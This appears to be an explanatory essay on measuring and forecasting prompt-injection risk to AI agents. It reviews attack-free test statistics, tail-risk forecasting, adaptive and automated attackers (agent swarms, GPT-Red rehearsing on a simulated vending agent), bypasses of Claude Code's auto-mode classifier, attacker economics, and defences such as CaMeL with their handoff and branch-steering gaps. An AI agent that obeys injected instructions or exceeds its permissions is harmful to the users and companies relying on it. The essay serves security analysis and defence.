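After 129 scenarios without a successful attack, the chance of another 129 without one is about 50%, and the chance of another 1,290 is about 9%. Few testers would start from the pessimistic assumption behind these figures, but a tester who expects better odds needs a reason from outside the test, such as knowing that the agent has no tool for sending money.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but conclude that it isn't enough to demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such levels are very difficult to demonstrate with it.

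Their argument probably understates the difficulty for agents, because they assume that a program runs into its faults unpredictably during ordinary use. They insist that test cases be statistically representative of that use, and warn that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't predict its reliability in another. But an attacker looks for faults, so a weakness that ordinary mail would expose once in 5,000 years could turn up much sooner.

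### Forecasting from near misses

A tester who can't run millions of attempts can try to extrapolate from fewer. Anthropic's forecasting study, which tested requests for harmful information rather than prompt injections, is based on the fact that some failed attacks come closer to working than others. One attack might work once in 100 runs and another once in a million, though both would probably fail in a single run.

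The researchers use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour. They estimated it either by running the query many times and counting the harmful responses, or by calculating how likely the model was to write one particular harmful answer. The second method takes much less computation but misses other wordings of the same answer.

They then defined three measures of the risk from n queries:

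- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. For an email agent, this would be the success rate of the most effective message.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. This would be the share of messages that work reliably.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour if each runs once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

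The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 10,000 messages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one message works half of the time and the other 9,999 never work, both risks are 50%. The second case is more worrying for a company with 1,000 similar agents, because they could all receive the one message that works.

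All three measures depend mainly on the few most dangerous queries, and a small test will probably miss the worst ones. The researchers forecast the measures as follows.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test with 1,000 queries, the highest marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
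4. Plot the logarithm of those shares against the scores, and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods, predicts a nearly straight line for many kinds of data.
5. Extend the line to the top 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the best of 1,000 messages works 1% of the time and the tenth best works 0.1% of the time. If the line passes through those two points, each tenfold increase in messages multiplies ln p by two thirds. The best of 10,000 messages should then work about 4.6% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 13%.

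If the best of the original 1,000 had worked 2% of the time, the forecast for 100,000 would be 29%. Using ten points makes the forecast less sensitive to any one of them, but the researchers still list this sensitivity as a weakness.

Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a range of test sizes and models, forecasts of the worst-query risk were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten most dangerous, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, evidently because ordinary queries reveal little about the worst ones.

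If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, and it predicts that the best message will work 5% of the time, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. That range is wide, but the forecast could still warn a developer of a serious problem that the original test missed.

The larger difficulty for agents is the assumption that future queries will resemble the tested ones. The researchers generated both by giving a model the same instructions, and studied attackers who don't adapt. They say real attackers may adjust their queries to the model, and leave the effect of this to later research. They also didn't extrapolate beyond 1,000 times the size of the test.

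A tester also could not apply the method to the browser test with safeguards, because the ten highest measured success rates are all zero. The tester would first have to repeat each attack until some of them worked. In one experiment, the researchers ran each query 100 times, and raised this to 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. Running each of the 129 browser scenarios 500 times would take 64,500 agent runs, and might still produce fewer than ten usable points.

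### Later forecasting methods

Research since then has mostly made the estimates more accurate or reduced the computation they need. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used extreme value theory to forecast the chance that the worst of n new queries would exceed a given level of risk. It made the forecast from a random 30% of 7,725 harmful queries and found that the forecast described the other 70% well.

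This was a fairly easy test. The 7,725 queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so a random split would put versions of nearly every original in both parts, whereas an attacker's new idea may not resemble any of the originals. The effective number of queries was probably closer to 309 than to 7,725. The forecast also covered only about twice as many queries as it was based on.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for such forecasts that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. An estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high can waste the testers' effort. For an email agent, a forecast that is ten times too low is clearly worse than one that is ten times too high. The paper also warns that jailbreaks can make rare failures much more common.

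*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the model to make its failures easier to forecast, rather than improving the forecasting method. During training, it repeatedly splits a set of tasks into a small part and a large part, and rewards the model when its worst results on the large part match the forecast from the small part. A predictable model would be easier to insure or to limit, but an attacker has no reason to send it tasks on which it is predictable.

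Testers still face a choice that *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes. They can sample realistic inputs, as OpenAI does when it simulates the use of a model before release. This gives a probability, but it can't measure events too rare to appear in the sample. Or they can search for inputs that make the model fail, which finds extreme failures but doesn't show how often they would occur in use.

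### No successes in 720 attempts, then most of 15

Claude Code's auto mode has undergone both kinds of test. Anthropic commissioned the 72-scenario test mentioned earlier from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which didn't show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand. Anthropic reported that with auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and none succeeded against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with a similar safeguard, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

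By the rule of three, the upper bound for Opus 5 is 4.1% of scenarios, or 0.42% of attempts if all attempts were independent. The test was also easier than it might have been, because Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which is too few to show how much protection auto mode added.

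Willison wrote the next day that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, which describes the successful attack mentioned earlier and notes that the samples were small. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five.

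Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. They are still enough to show that the attack works. If its true success rate were only 0.42%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

Crosley points out that the researcher's attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, and Willison later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection. It was still a compromise, but the bound applied only to attacks like those in the test, and the researcher had set out to find a different one.

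Anthropic closed the researcher's report without treating the attack as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, its position was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and restricting its network access. Anthropic had said in its original announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and had warned readers not to take the classifier's 7% miss rate in the Apollo Research tests as the rate on real traffic. The 0% needed the same warning just as much, but Anthropic didn't give one.

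Suppose one in 100 of the company's hostile messages uses a new method that works 60% of the time, and the other 99 never work. The overall rate is then 0.6%, which is above the 0.42% bound and would mean about 22 compromises a year. Testing the old attacks another million times would tighten the bound on their success rate, but wouldn't help predict how soon somebody will find a new one.

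## How much effort does an attacker need to succeed?

How soon somebody finds a new attack depends partly on how much they can spend on the search. The attacker budget is everything an attacker can put into finding a message that works. It has five main parts:

- attempts, meaning the number of messages the attacker can try on the target or on a copy of it
- computing cost, which covers running an AI model that writes attacks and perhaps training it first
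- skill, including experience from earlier attacks
- knowledge of the target, such as its model, its tools, its defences and the user's task
- feedback, which can range from a full record of what the agent did to no reply at all

An adaptive attacker is a person or program that uses this feedback to improve the next attempt.

*Towards operational measures of computer security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker needs to cause a breach. Reliability engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails, but time is a poor measure of security because even an insecure system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

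A human attacker's effort is hard to measure. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* assumes that it would include the attacker's education, skill and experience, and a week of an expert's time isn't equivalent to a week of a student's. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment to start collecting the data. Effort is easier to measure for AI attackers, because a tester can run the same attacking model against every target with the same number of queries.

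### The same target, a better attacker

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven models in 100 scenarios where the attacker's goal was harmless. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record some health readings. With goals like this, the test mainly measures whether a model ignores instructions from outsiders.

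Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked on each scenario. Each copy could query the target up to 20 times, for up to 320 queries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every query failed, which is 100% minus ASR@k.

| Target | Three weaker attackers, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
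| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73–77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70–82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11–17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7–9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7–8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3–7% | 1% | 1% |

The three weaker attackers, all Gemini Flash models, did not break any scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. (Another result in the study gives a resistance rate of 99.1% against one of the three, so the true figure may be just short of 100%.) With only those results, a tester could have used the rule of three to conclude that at most 3% of such scenarios were vulnerable. But when Gemini 4 Argon was itself the attacker, it broke 13% of them with the same number of queries. The 3% bound was reasonable for the weaker attackers but did not hold for a stronger one.

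A tester can also convert these results into an effort to breach. If attackers keep breaking the remaining scenarios at a steady rate, the weaker attackers would need roughly 330 to 400 queries to break half of the scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gemini 4 Argon would need about 100.

The steady rate fits these results surprisingly well. From the 34% of scenarios that survived 150 queries, it predicts that 10% would survive 320, as measured. For Gemini 4 Argon as the target, it predicts that 74% would survive 320, and the measured figure was 66%. In the earlier tests with hundreds of attempts, progress slowed because the weak scenarios broke first. Here the later queries worked at least as well as the early ones, probably because the attackers were learning from each other's results. A company therefore can't assume that an attacker who has failed 150 times has good reason to give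 up.

Models look much safer when tested with reused attacks. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks transferred from Gray Swan's competitions succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Like the 0.2% for Claude Opus 5, these results are weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed if they could adapt to the new model.

The one-third success rate against Gemini 4 Argon may not apply to real attacks. Harmful goals are probably harder to achieve than harmless ones, and the experimenters had switched off Google's defences outside the model. In their smaller test on AgentDojo with those defences on, an attacker using GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries.

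An estimate of the effort an attack takes can become outdated when a stronger attacking model comes out, so it would help to predict how well new models will attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's general hacking ability predicts how well it attacks agents. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while four weaker attackers scored between 22% and 54%. But the pattern depends mostly on Gemini 4 Argon. GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, yet each broke about 3% of scenarios when attacking Gemini 4 Argon. Until there is a better predictor, testers should publish the attacking model and the date with every result, and rerun the test when a stronger attacker comes out.

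### Skill, knowledge and feedback

Access to the target's reasoning and a record of earlier attacks can matter as much as the number of queries. When Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack Gemini 4 Argon, letting the attacker read the target's reasoning reduced the share of scenarios in which the target resisted from 100% to 92%. Keeping a record had a larger effect in another test, in which Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started each one afresh, and in 5% when the attacker could keep a record of what had worked in earlier scenarios.

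In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one model trained to resist injections, a static attack set succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time.

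One defence runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The attackers beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time when they knew. Keeping the defence secret therefore helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all, so they set no tight limit on computing. Their results don't show how much effort that takes. They argue that developers shouldn't treat a defence as fundamentally secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for a defence that claims to stop every attack, but a company might still benefit from one that takes a day's computing to beat.

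In 2025, people were still better attackers than automated programs. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues studied, people in a competition collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favoured the people because there were more than 500 of them and only one had to succeed.

By July 2026, automated attackers had overtaken people on at least one test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing as it used for post-training (the later stage of training) its recent GPT-5 models. On scenarios from the IPI competition, the model found more working attacks than the human participants had. Few criminals could afford to train such a model, but they may not need to, because GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this, roughly matched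 the human attackers with a single attack and beat them when it could query the target.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and then found that fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against it, a substantial improvement on earlier models. This result is weaker evidence about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had been trained against GPT-Red.

The effect of repeated attempts is hard to separate from the effect of adapting between them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested models in 21 scenarios over up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw each reply and could change its approach, while the target remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

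Much of that rise could come simply from having more tries. An attacker with a 1% chance in every round would succeed about 14% of the time over 15 rounds without learning anything. The benchmark is good evidence that a one-round test understates the risk, but weaker evidence of how much adaptation adds. Variety among attackers also helped, with three attacking models together finding up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

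### Practising in private

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests permissive because real attackers seldom know the target's setup and every attempt risks exposing them. These reasons are weaker against an attacker who practises on a copy of the target, since that attacker risks exposure only when sending the final message.

Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a small vending machine business in OpenAI's office and deals with its customers. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Against the real agent, it achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, make the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A criminal would have had to build the simulation without help, but the experiment shows that an attack developed in a simulation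 can work on a real business.

Practice also makes detection much less protective. In the earlier example, where the company noticed 5% of failed attempts, an attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt had about a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked. For a rehearsed message with a 50% chance, roughly the rate in the IPI competition's reruns, the same formula gives 95%. Even if practice on a poor copy gave only a 10% chance per attempt, the attacker would succeed 69% of the time. If the company noticed every failed attempt, the message with a 50% chance would still succeed half of the time.

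The strength of Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how closely the attacker's copy must match the real agent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes access to the model from knowledge of the user's exact task. Attacks designed to work across many tasks did at least as well as attacks designed for one known task, although the attackers still knew which tools the agent had. But attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Hiding its agents' tasks would therefore probably do little to protect the company, but an attacker who can't practise on the right model is at a real disadvantage.

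A developer that hosts its model can watch for customers who keep testing injections and close their accounts. Nobody can do that when an attacker runs a model with public weights on private machines. The three models with public weights in the DeepMind study were also among the easiest to break, so a company that chooses one for its email agents should rely less on the model's own resistance to injections.

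A bug bounty, in which a developer pays outsiders for successful attacks, would test Anthropic's argument more directly. The company's earlier system cards included results from a live bounty on its latest models, but it was still setting up the bounty for Claude Opus 5 when it released that model in July 2026.

### When is an attack worth the money?

A bounty can also help estimate the cost of an attack. If a developer offers $10,000 for a working message and many skilled people search for a month without success, finding one probably takes more than $10,000 worth of somebody's time. If somebody claims the reward on the first day, it probably takes less.

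Query counts give another rough estimate of the cost per successful attack. If each query in the DeepMind study cost $1, an invented price that includes the attacking model's own work, attacking all 100 scenarios would cost at most $32,000. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34 of them when attacking a copy of itself, which comes to about $940 per success. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cost per success would be about $360.

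Whether $940 is expensive depends on how many agents the message works on and what each compromise earns:

expected profit = agents reached × (chance of success × gain − cost per agent) − cost of finding the message

Blocking an attacker's message quickly can make the attack unprofitable even when the message works well. If the message costs almost nothing to send, works on half of the agents and earns $20 each time it succeeds, the attacker has to reach 94 agents to recover an upfront cost of about $940. Reaching all 1,000 of the company's agents would bring a profit of about $9,000. If the company blocked the message after 50 agents had read it, the attacker would lose about $440.

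Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, has used this kind of reasoning to explain why few internet users fall victim to attacks even though many neglect basic precautions. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take work for each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average and whose wealth outsiders can see.

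*Security, Cybercrime and Scale* rejects the common assumption that an attacker will try everything, at least for ordinary internet crime. Criminals need to expect a profit, which rules out many technically possible attacks. Herley points out in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that they also lose money on targets that yield nothing. When worthwhile victims are rare, an attacker can profitably pursue only a small fraction of them.

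An attack that succeeds in the laboratory may not succeed in practice, because an attacker often can't tell from an email address whether an agent reads the mail, which model it runs on or whether it can pay invoices. Each message that fails also gives someone a chance to report it, and a report could make a message that cost $940 worthless.

But agents weaken Herley's argument. If 1,000 agents share a model, an attacker can spread the cost of a long search for a working attack over all of them, and over other companies that use the same model. AI can also do the tailoring that made targeted attacks expensive. As more companies adopt agents, fewer of the attacker's messages will reach companies that don't have them. Some attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, don't need to make a profit.

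### Limits that hold at any budget

Most defences make an attack harder without ruling it out. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, turning on the probes cut the number of scenarios the attacker broke from 13 to 4 out of 40. Each scenario faced 200 attempts, and nobody knows how many of the other 36 the attacker would break with 20,000. A company facing an attacker with an unlimited budget can count only on limits that still hold after a message has compromised the model.

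The simplest such limit is to withhold tools that the agent doesn't need. Finer restrictions are easy to get wrong. Aljumaily and colleagues tested four kinds of permission system against 33 variants of harmful actions. A list of allowed tools let through 27, simple checks on the details of each action 18, stricter checks 6, and permissions tied to the user's task 1.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds the limits into how the agent works. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), suppose an employee asks the agent to summarize a supplier's latest email and send the summary to a colleague.

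1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, summarise it, send the summary to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. A second model reads the email and writes the summary, but it has no tools.
3. The software labels the summary with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks those labels against the company's rules.

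An injection in the supplier's email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. This is true of any wording, so the guarantee will still hold as attackers improve. It doesn't depend on running millions of tests, although the software has to be free of mistakes.

The guarantee makes agents less useful. Aljumaily and colleagues cite results showing that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The drop was larger in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested groups of agents on harder professional tasks with many steps. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

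Agents that work through a screen lose more performance under CaMeL, because the planner has to prepare for everything that might appear on the screen without seeing it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that the plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

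FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, also labels data and checks the labels before important actions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), it stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules, but some attacks got through without them, so a company that buys such a system still has to write good rules for it. The extra machinery alone reduced the agent's usefulness by 6.3%.

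CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. The first agent treats an email as untrusted but may include some of its text in the instructions it sends to the second, which then treats that text as coming from its user. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and every remaining success used this handoff. The 0.2% came from a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who targeted the handoff would probably succeed more often. A modified version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data separately reduced the measured rate to 0.0%.

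Another gap is branch steering, in which an attacker makes the agent take the wrong step among several that the plan allows. If the plan includes closing a pop-up, misleading content on the page may get the agent to click something else. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing in advance which websites and tools each branch of the plan may use. That limits the damage, but an attacker may still choose among the permitted actions.

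*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three further weaknesses. CaMeL trusts the user's request, which may contain text the user copied from a stranger. It doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent's output false. An attacker may also be able to infer private information, for instance from how long the agent takes.

CaMeL also can't easily handle tasks where the email itself determines what the agent should do, such as "deal with whatever this customer needs". A plan written before anyone reads the email is a fixed rule, so it has the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described in the travel refund example.

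People can approve the actions the rules can't settle. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with built-in guarantees needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than a basic agent and completed as many tasks. It assumed the reviewer would stop every harmful action. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a less reliable reviewer working without a permission system. Even when the reviewer never got tired, an attacker who could keep asking got a severe action approved in 93% of runs. They propose automatically refusing all further requests after a set number.

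One useful rule for the company's invoice-paying agents would be to allow payments only to supplier accounts already on file. As long as the agents can't edit that list, no injection could make them pay a new account. An attacker might still trick them into paying a real supplier money the company doesn't owe, but would profit much less from it.
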